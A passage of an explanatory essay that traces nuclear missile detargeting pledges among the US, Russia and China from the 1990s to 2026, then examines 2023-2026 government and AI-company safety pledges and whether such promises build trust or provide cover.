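J. Michael Waller, who had testified against Clinton's use of the Russian pledge in 1997, attacked the new agreement in the Washington Times on 6 July. He argued that by asking China to stop aiming missiles at American cities, Clinton had admitted that his earlier assurances were untrue. By Waller's latest count, Clinton had told the public in 131 speeches that no missiles were aimed at the United States, and in at least 32 of them he had said this was true of every country's missiles.

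Reporters had already asked Bacon about the contradiction. Waller quotes him as answering that the president had tied the claim to Russia "the vast majority of times". Bacon allowed that Clinton might have left Russia out "one time", and said that if so, it was a mistake. His first point was fair, since about three-quarters of the statements did refer to Russia. But Clinton left Russia out in dozens of prepared speeches, too many for it to have been a mistake. Waller printed examples, in nearly identical words, from New York, New Hampshire, Philadelphia and Ohio between October 1995 and August 1996.

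The request to China did not by itself prove that Chinese missiles had been aimed at the United States. The United States made the same promise in Beijing when, by the Pentagon's account, its own missiles had already been detargeted for four years. If Chinese missiles had no preset targets, Clinton's broadest claim may have been literally true when he made it.

That would not have helped Clinton much, because he had no basis for making it. His officials were also telling reporters that everybody knew China had weapons targeted on the United States. If they meant "targeted" in the ordinary sense, his statement to voters was false. If they meant only that China had plans to attack American cities, his statement was true but gave voters no reason to feel safe.

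Waller called the agreement a "fig leaf" and predicted that Clinton would soon boast that no Chinese missiles were aimed at America's children. If he did, the administration could now point to a Chinese promise, but it still had no way of knowing whether China was keeping it.

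## What became of the pledges from 1999 to 2026

China and the United States had their first crisis within a year of their detargeting pledge. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and blamed an outdated map, an explanation many people in China did not believe. China broke off military contacts and arms control talks, but neither government is known to have withdrawn the pledge or appealed to it.

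China's decision to suspend military visits rather than the detargeting pledge is easy to understand. The other side notices a cancelled visit the same day, and both governments can resume visits later without embarrassment. Announcing that Chinese missiles were again aimed at American cities would have caused far more alarm, and nobody outside China could have confirmed the change. The pledge survived the bombing but did not visibly help calm the dispute.

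### The five powers' statement of 2000

On 1 May 2000 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at any State". Their joint statement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 May 2000* (2000), was the broadest promise yet. They are the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, and its other members were pressing them to disarm at a review conference in New York.

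The earlier pledges protected only the countries that made them, or covered only strategic weapons. This one covered all of the five countries' nuclear weapons and protected every country. But the five described only how their weapons were set that day, without promising to keep them that way. They also offered no way to check, although in the same statement they called for a nuclear test ban and a ban on making bomb material that would both be "internationally and effectively verifiable".

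*Equivocal Commitments* (Johnson, 2000), a briefing from the conference, reported that the declaration on targets was the only new item in the statement's 23 paragraphs. Other delegations had asked for much more. Seven countries, including Mexico, wanted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals, and as interim steps they proposed de-alerting and taking warheads off missiles. The five had struggled to agree among themselves about missile defence and bomb material. Detargeting was something they could announce without any of them giving anything up. Johnson reported that some delegates were relieved to see the five present a united position despite their divisions, while others were cynical about a nuclear club that stuck together to protect its privileges. The five accepted the "unequivocal undertaking" in the conference's final document later that month, but without a date.

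In the paragraph after the one on targets, the five looked forward to a further arms-reduction treaty, START III, and to "preserving and strengthening" the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States and Russia never concluded START III, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Both failures were public, but any of the five could have restored its wartime targets without anybody else seeing it.

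### China invokes its pledge in 2002

The clearest case of one government holding another to one of the pledges began in March 2002, when American newspapers reported on a classified Pentagon review. The review called for plans to use nuclear weapons against at least seven countries: China, Russia, Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria. It considered a war over Taiwan among other situations. China's foreign ministry said it was "deeply shocked", demanded an explanation and reminded the United States that the two countries had agreed not to target each other (Stoullig, *New US Proposals Could Quash Nuclear Taboos*, Agence France-Presse, 2002).

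Vice President Dick Cheney replied in London on 11 March that the United States did not aim its nuclear weapons at "any nation" on a "day-to-day basis", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 March, 2002* (2002). This was probably true, but it did not address China's complaint, which was about a war plan rather than the missiles' settings. The 1998 pledge did not cover plans, so Cheney could cite American compliance while the planning continued.

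China also seems to have gained nothing extra from its agreement. Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, demanded an explanation too, as did others with less basis for doing so. Iran had no detargeting agreement with Washington, but it condemned the report, and Cheney's assurance about "any nation" applied to Iran as fully as to China.

Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018), in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, described American strike plans as still directed mainly against Russian and Chinese nuclear forces, 24 years after the pledge with Russia and 20 years after the one with China. They wrote that the United States had enough weapons on alert to carry out these plans at once. They put the number of aim points for such a strategy at 905 and argued that the United States could deter an attack with 445.

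### Putin threatens to aim again

In 2007 Vladimir Putin threatened to end detargeting over a US plan to put missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. The United States said they were for defence against Iran, but Putin said they threatened Russia. In an interview that June, an Italian journalist asked whether Russia would go back to aiming nuclear forces at European cities. "Of course we must have new targets in Europe," Putin replied, according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *[W]e must have new targets in Europe* (2007). He called the choice between ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and some new system "a matter of technology".

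VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, mentioned this alongside Russia's promise after the Cold War to remove European targets from its missiles. It is unclear which promise Putin was threatening to break. Yeltsin made his 1997 offer in Paris to the countries that had signed the Founding Act, and Poland and the Czech Republic did not join NATO until 1999. The 2000 statement did cover them, because it applied to every state.

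The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian judged that the threat had a clear political message but "few practical implications", since crews could aim a missile in minutes. President George W. Bush said that no military response would be needed if Russia retargeted Europe, because the United States and Russia were not at war, according to the Acronym Institute's *President Bush response to Putin's comments on missile defence* (2007).

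Putin next warned Ukraine. On 12 February 2008, standing beside the Ukrainian president, Viktor Yushchenko, he said that if Ukraine joined NATO and accepted American missile defences, Russia "would have to target its nuclear offensive systems at Ukraine", according to a Kremlin transcript quoted by the American Foreign Policy Council. Yushchenko replied that Ukraine's constitution did not allow foreign bases on its territory, The Moscow Times (2008) reported. Two days later Putin repeated the warning, and the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called it "unhelpful and really reprehensible", according to VOA. Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil on the same day that Clinton and Yeltsin announced the first detargeting pledge.

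A threat to aim missiles works only on people who believe the missiles are not already aimed, and the pledges had encouraged that belief. The pledges therefore let Putin frighten his neighbours without moving a weapon or spending money, and withdraw the threat just as easily. Whether Russia ever set the targets is unknown. If Bruce Blair was right that Russian missiles kept several wartime targets in memory after 1994, some of those targets may have been in Europe all along.

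In the same 2007 interview, Putin cited inspections to argue that Russia had complied with the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, saying "our western partners check and see everything". He could not have said that about where Russia's missiles were aimed. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007, the other members knew at once because their inspectors could no longer visit.

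### Obama and Hu repeat the promise

The United States and China renewed their pledge during Barack Obama's first visit to Beijing. In the *U.S.-China Joint Statement* of 17 November 2009 (USC U.S.-China Institute, 2009), he and President Hu Jintao "reaffirmed their commitment made on 27 June 1998" not to target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. China also published the sentence in its state-run magazine Beijing Review (2009).

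The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favours arms control, saw this as a reversal of the Bush administration's 2002 decision to aim nuclear weapons at China, according to Global Security Newswire's *China, U.S. Remove Each Other From Nuclear Crosshairs* (2009). That reading is doubtful. The leaked 2002 review concerned plans, and Cheney had said the weapons were not aimed at anyone. The 2009 sentence did not mention plans, and nothing suggests that anyone changed a missile's setting because of it.

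Obama and Hu's statement did settle the smaller question of whether the 1998 pledge would outlast the two presidents who made it. They had announced it orally and had since left office, so a successor could have let it lapse without saying so. Obama and Hu reaffirmed it in a section about building "strategic trust", but the visits they planned elsewhere in the statement, by the American defense secretary and the two countries' top military officers, were more useful for building trust. The visits gave each side a chance to ask questions, though they were vulnerable to bad relations. China had cut off such visits, among other contacts, after the Belgrade bombing.

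### January and February 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear powers issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. They reiterated "the validity of our previous statements on de-targeting" and reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons "are targeted at each other or at any other State". China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, pointed out that it was the five leaders' first joint statement on nuclear weapons (Global Times, 2022). The Russian state agency TASS gave the sentence on targets its own subheading.

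Russia already had more than 100,000 soldiers near Ukraine's borders, and it invaded on 24 February, just over seven weeks later. Three days after that, Putin ordered the defence minister and the chief of the general staff to put Russia's deterrent forces on a "special mode of combat duty". Few people outside the Russian military knew what the phrase meant. The defence minister reported that extra staff had gone on duty at the command posts, and American officials said they saw no unusual movement of nuclear weapons.

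The order may or may not have broken the January statement. Crews can go on higher alert without loading targets, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have loaded them. Other governments watched for submarines leaving port, mobile missiles leaving their garages and warheads leaving storage. The earlier promise about targets could not help them judge how serious the order was.

The American government did accuse Russia of betraying the January statement, but its complaint did not mention targets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), published that October, noted that the five leaders had described their nuclear weapons as defensive and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It said that Russia's "rhetoric and actions in Ukraine" undermined the statement. Putin had made his nuclear threats in public, so the Pentagon could compare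 them with what he had signed.

The same review contains the best evidence that one of the pledges outlasted good relations. Eight months into the war, the Pentagon wrote that it was continuing its "longstanding practice of open-ocean targeting". It described this as a confidence-building measure and an American practice, and did not mention any duty to Russia or China. The administration could easily have ended the practice to punish Moscow, though it would have gained no military advantage.

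### What inspections added

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and each could send up to 18 inspection teams a year to the other's bases. A team arriving at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so they could count the warheads. Because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, any false entry on the list risked being discovered.

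The Pentagon's 2022 review said that US ICBMs were aimed at the oceans and, in the next sentence, that each carried only one warhead. The treaty figures for September 2022, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, support the warhead claim, listing 396 deployed Minuteman III missiles with 396 warheads. In earlier years Russian inspectors had also been able to open missiles and look, but they had to take the Pentagon's word for the ocean targets.

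Both countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Arms Control Association's *Biden's Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies* reports that Putin and President Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 and that the United States paused the two countries' arms control dialogue after the invasion. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped supplying data. Americans could still count silos and submarines from space, but they could no longer open a missile and count its warheads, so that part of the treaty had become a promise much like detargeting. The treaty expired in February 2026.

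The detargeting pledges have lasted longer than New START. The first is more than 32 years old, while New START lasted 15 years, with inspections for only nine. But a pledge tends to last when nobody can detect violations, because the other side never has to decide how to respond to one. New START ended in stages that both governments could see, and both learned something about the state of their relations from each stage. The inspections also left each side with good knowledge of the other's missiles as of 2020, which would lose its value only gradually.

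Some less demanding arrangements also produce information. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches. China has a similar arrangement with Russia but none with the United States, although it gave notice of two long-range missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. Launch notices don't limit anyone's forces, but radar and satellites soon show whether they were accurate, and would expose a country that repeatedly failed to give them. On 11 September 2001, the United States also used the round-the-clock centres that handle American and Russian notices to assure the Kremlin that heightened American defences were not directed at Russia.

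### Where the pledges stand in late 2026

The promise between China and Russia has the firmest standing. Their 2001 friendship treaty includes both of the nuclear promises they first made in 1994. On 20 May 2026, Putin and Xi Jinping confirmed the treaty's extension and said they would continue to observe it strictly, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Putin, Xi Adopt Joint Statement on Deepening Russia-China Ties* (2026).

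The nuclear passages of Russia and China's recent statements are mostly about other countries' weapons. In May 2025 they condemned Golden Dome, the American plan for a global missile defence, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. A year later they called on nuclear powers and their allies to give up "joint nuclear missions", the NATO practice of stationing American bombs in allied countries, according to *Россия и Китай призвали другие страны отказаться от «совместных ядерных миссий»* on the Russian defence news site VPK.name.

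China has meanwhile tried to restrain Russia by other means. Russian officials and commentators talked more openly in 2026 about using tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and China warned Russia against doing so before that summer's NATO summit. LB.ua's *Китай висунув ультиматум Росії щодо використання ядерної зброї проти України* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, explained that Russia had to listen because it bought more than 90 per cent of the sanctioned technology for its missiles and drones from China. Experts cited in the report expected movements of troops and equipment to reveal Russia's intentions better than its words, and Western intelligence had not seen any such movements.

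The American position is harder to establish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that there would be no new Nuclear Posture Review because the 2018 one was sufficient. The Pentagon later began a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). In August, Colby said that he had no change of policy to announce and that the public would not see the result, according to a recording obtained by Breaking Defense (2026). Open-ocean targeting may well continue, since nobody in the administration is known to have objected to it, but the last posture review to confirm it was the Biden administration's in 2022.

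On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. They set no timetable or weapons limits, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* noted. Neither commitment covers where missiles are aimed.

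| Promise | Latest known affirmation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia, 1994 | January 2022, in the five powers' statement | Unknown, though neither is known to have withdrawn |
| China and Russia, 1994 | May 2026, through the extended treaty | Affirmed |
| United States and China, 1998 | November 2009 by name, and January 2022 in the five powers' statement | Unknown, though neither is known to have withdrawn |
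| Five powers, no state targeted, 2000 | January 2022 | Unknown since Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| American ocean targeting | October 2022 | Unknown, because the current review is secret |

An affirmation shows only what a government was willing to say on that date.

The Chinese-American pledge may matter more now than it did when Clinton and Jiang made it in 1998. At that time China's long-range missiles probably stood unfuelled and without warheads. China has since built hundreds of silos for solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, and American officials believe that it has put missiles in many of them. In its 2022 review, the Pentagon expected China to have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030. The pledge's terms allowed this build-up and did nothing to slow it. If some of the new missiles now stand ready with warheads attached, their target settings could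 determine where one launched by mistake would land. China has not said what those settings are.

### What the pledges caused

Good relations are a simpler explanation for most of the good behaviour that accompanied the pledges. China and Russia settled their border and thinned out the troops along it because they had stopped expecting to fight. Obama and Hu repeated the 1998 promise during a friendly visit meant to produce such statements. If no one had thought of detargeting, the presidents would have found another way to say that they were on good terms.

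The January 2022 statement does not fit this pattern, because the five leaders affirmed detargeting when relations between Russia and the West were worse than at any time since the Cold War. All five, including a president who was about to start a war, could probably repeat the promise because it required little of them. The promise may instead have been strong enough to survive a crisis. In either case, other governments learned nothing from Russia's renewed pledge about what Russia would do next.

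The pledges led the United States to aim its Minuteman missiles at the oceans and keep them aimed there, which good relations do not explain. In February 1992 Bush and Yeltsin declared that their countries were no longer potential adversaries, but the missiles remained aimed at Russian targets for two more years. The United States changed the targets only after Clinton had made a specific promise with a deadline. In 2022 the Pentagon said the practice continued, although by then it was calling Russia an enduring existential threat. Once the ocean setting was routine, someone would have had to argue for undoing it, and there was little to gain.

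If the Pentagon's account is accurate, people in Russia and China have had some protection against an accidental American launch for about three decades. The five powers did not say in either of their statements whether Russia's settings give Americans and Europeans the same protection.

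## AI pledges by governments and companies, 2023–2026

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their countries' first joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons. Like the 1998 detargeting agreement, it was one sentence long and gave neither country a way to check on the other. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi reached several looser understandings about AI. That year, American AI companies also signed a safety pledge, and one of them withdrew a separate safety pledge.

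### Human control over nuclear weapons

According to the White House's account of the Lima meeting, the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account includes both points.

Three similar promises were already more than two years old. In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence promised, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The next month, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon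 repeated the American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the process can continue.

The three Western governments said their promise was consistent with long-standing policy, so by their own account they had nothing to change. Biden and Xi announced no changes to their forces either.

The Western promise covers more than the Lima statement because it includes actions that inform a decision. Suppose that in the false alarm of 1995, software had identified the Norwegian rocket as an American missile and no officer had reviewed the result. Yeltsin would still have made the decision himself, as the Lima statement requires, but the software's result would have informed it. The Western promise would also require a person to take part in the identification, if that step counted as "critical".

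The American government tried for almost two years to get other countries to make the same commitment. In February 2023 the State Department included it in a draft declaration on the military use of AI, but left it out of the version that other countries joined that November. The same month, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. When they met in California a few days later, they agreed only to hold talks about AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva later that month. China made its commitment in Lima six months later, but Russia was not a party to it.

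Biden and Xi did not define "human control", arrange inspections or set a date for further talks. In December 2024 Congress wrote a related principle into the annual defence law, making it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This gave the American side of the promise some basis in domestic law before Biden left office the following month.

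Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did not repeat the promise in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026, and the White House published a fact sheet on the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the passage on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange to take place by November. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

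Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

China's account matched the White House's on the main points. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. They differed over the name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, while Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

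These promises required the two governments to send officials to a meeting and set up a line of communication, but not to change how their companies developed AI or how their armed forces used it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. A government that kept quiet about a dangerous failure in one of its AI systems could therefore argue that the failure had not been serious enough to report.

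The American negotiators had apparently wanted something more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. According to Stan, the United States proposed in those talks an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The published description of the channel includes no such threshold.

American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The September agreement contained no American promise to slow down, and Trump publicly ruled one out on 26 September, while the two governments were describing what they had agreed. He told reporters outside the White House that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead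 over China at a year or more and said that China wanted to stop American progress. According to CBS News, he also opposed sharing the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. The Korea Times thought the fact sheet probably referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi did discuss AI. But Xinhua's English account of that meeting does not mention the dialogue, and neither do the reports by Reuters and NPR on what Bessent and Trump said when they got home. Both governments met their deadline if the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange, but neither had drawn attention to a separate meeting of officials, if that was what they had promised.

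### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

China published its account of the Shenzhen meeting the same day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which gives Xi's view, not a joint decision. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention military uses. The account records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that according to the Chinese readout both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI.

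The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks, so the American version, which grew over two days, comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists. On the day of the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo gives some figures in yen and may have translated the interview back into English, so these may not be Trump's exact words. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also warned that day that regulation could hamper innovation.

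On 20 November, back at the White House, Trump told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He and Xi had therefore agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump said that there would be guardrails, not that he and Xi had already agreed on any.

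Bessent was more definite in an interview with CNBC the same day, saying the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

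| Subject | American officials | Xinhua's English account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes (Bessent) | AI should always remain under human control (Xi) |
| Autonomous military action | None for "major military actions" (Bessent) | Not mentioned |
| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails", not yet defined (Trump) | Not mentioned |
| Further work | Cooperation on "reasonable regulations" (Trump) | Closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks (Xi) |

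The two accounts are compatible. A requirement that AI always remain under human control would also apply to armies, and Xi may have said more than his officials published. But the evidence for an agreement on military decisions is Bessent's description, and China's published account does not confirm it. Jiang Zemin and Clinton, by contrast, announced their detargeting agreement side by side and in nearly the same words.

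Bessent's own versions also differ. In the first, humans take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, which would include a drone's choice of a single target. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy this version by ordering an attack by a thousand drones that then choose all their own targets. Bessent did not say how large an operation has to be to count as major.

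Bessent's wording is broader than Biden and Xi's Lima statement, because he was talking about military action in general and the statement covered only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because Biden and Xi promised human "control" of the decision, whereas an officer who merely watches a screen could be said to be "involved".

A reporter asked Bessent how the United States could join China in limiting military AI while trying to win the race to develop it. He replied that the two were unrelated. In the same interview he called Chinese AI models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based attacks and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. At his news conference, Trump proposed the guardrails and also said, "whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) and others reported. He told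 Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

Neither government has announced a change in its weapons or military rules because of the meeting. The Pentagon was already planning to use more autonomy. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). The command could operate within the limits Bessent described if people keep ordering its major operations. In June, Democratic Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces as they adopt AI. Congress has not passed either. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whatever China did, and Congress could question officials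 about whether they were obeying it.

The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' questions about the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The presidents' next chance to explain it is in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

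### New chip rules three days before the summit

On 16 November, three days before the two presidents planned to discuss safety in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Earlier controls had dealt mainly with chip sales. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power over the internet. The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes the aim as thwarting China's ability to train the most advanced AI models.

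China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. When Bessent described the agreement on military AI, he was defending rules that his department had helped draft.

The restrictions also strained the trade truce of 2025, under which the Trump administration had an understanding with China that it would hold off new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of critical minerals. American officials complained that the minerals were not arriving in the expected quantities or at the expected pace. Each government could therefore accuse the other of falling short and cite shipments or published rules as evidence. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

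Trump did not soften the restrictions after the summit. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. Bessent said the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, three days after saying that the United States would not slow AI development, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six American technology companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to "self-police" their development of AI. They promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for AI.

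The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Unlike the understandings with China, the accord includes a way to check compliance, since an outside auditor would review each company's controls. Shareholders and reporters can also check whether a company has set up a board committee. How much an audit reveals will depend on what the auditor is allowed to examine and whether the companies publish the findings.

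The companies did not promise to slow down or stop at any particular level of danger. Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. He also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had once made a promise that went further than the accord. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could do and set out the safeguards each level required. Regardless of what its competitors did, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable faster than it could build the safeguards.

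Anthropic made most of the judgments itself. Its staff tested whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and its leaders decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The company published the policy and reports on its tests, so outsiders could compare its conduct with its promises, but they could not force it to pause. Anthropic is not known to have paused training under the policy. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that required them.

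A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish plans for improving its safeguards and to issue regular reports on the risks of its models.

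Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep a unilateral commitment while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

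Anyone could read the old policy beside the new one, and journalists reported the change within hours.

Anthropic has since slowed some of its work anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it announced that it had paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

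## Whether AI pledges of this kind build trust or provide cover

A pledge builds trust if it gives a rival good reason to trust the government that made it more, and it provides cover if it mainly makes that government look careful while its behaviour stays the same. One pledge can do both, because rivals and voters know different things about what it means. When Clinton told Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children, Russian generals knew how quickly the missiles could be retargeted, but most of his listeners probably did not.

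### Why rivals believe some promises

A government that wants peace and one that is planning an attack will both say they want peace. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for an honest leader to stand out. One is to sink costs, which means paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation. The other is to tie hands, which means making a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. An honest leader loses nothing by tying hands, since they intend to keep the commitment, but a dishonest leader risks being punished.

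Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the prospect of a political penalty for breaking one's word does more to make threats credible than promises of restraint. Voters who dislike a rival country have little reason to punish a president for breaking a promise to it. In experiments that Yoder cites, breaking an assurance brought a smaller penalty than abandoning a threat, or none at all. The evidence is mixed, since *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a survey experiment in which such penalties did make assurances credible. Whichever finding is right, detargeting could hardly have exposed a president to this penalty, because voters were unlikely to find out if he broke the promise.

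Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can overcome mutual mistrust if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He used this model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. By this standard, detargeting was a poor signal of trustworthiness because it involved almost no risk.

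Scholars disagree about how often a suitable gesture exists. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe one camp that thinks states must always assume the worst about each other, and another that thinks a peaceful state can always find a gesture that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that it is too risky to make. Yoder's later article explains why a peaceful state may not find one. A country that scraps weapons to reassure one rival also has fewer to use against others, so even a peaceful government may make only small gestures, which a hostile government can copy without giving up much.

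The American psychologist Charles Osgood was more optimistic about small gestures. In 1962 he proposed a strategy called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. As a Macmillan textbook explains, one side announces that it wants to reduce tension and then makes one or more small conciliatory moves, while keeping its ability to retaliate. It invites the other side to respond in kind and continues for some time even if the first response is disappointing. Bush and Gorbachev did much the same when they exchanged unilateral cuts in 1991.

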